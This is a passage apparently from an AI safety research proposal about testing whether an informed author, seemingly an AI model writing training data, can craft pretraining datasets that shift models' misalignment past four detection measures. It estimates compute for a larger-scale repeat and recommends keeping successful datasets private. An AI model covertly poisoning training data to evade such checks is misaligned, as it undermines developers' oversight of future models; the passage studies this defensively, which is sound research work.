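Testing the most worrying dispositions would probably take a larger model. *Alignment Pretraining* found that pretraining text about AI behaviour changed the misalignment scores of models with 6.9 billion parameters, and that later training weakened this effect but did not remove it. At the same number of tokens per parameter, each run of that size needs about 48 times as much compute as a run in the smaller experiment. Repeating the experiment at that size with just ten datasets would take about 54,000 chip-hours, nearly four times the total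 for the smaller one.

If the informed author got effects past all four measures even at the smaller scale, developers would know that the design is inadequate against present AI systems. If the author failed, the result would apply only to that author, and developers would need to repeat the experiment with each more capable model they allow to write data. Either way, the researchers should publish the rates but keep any successful datasets private.
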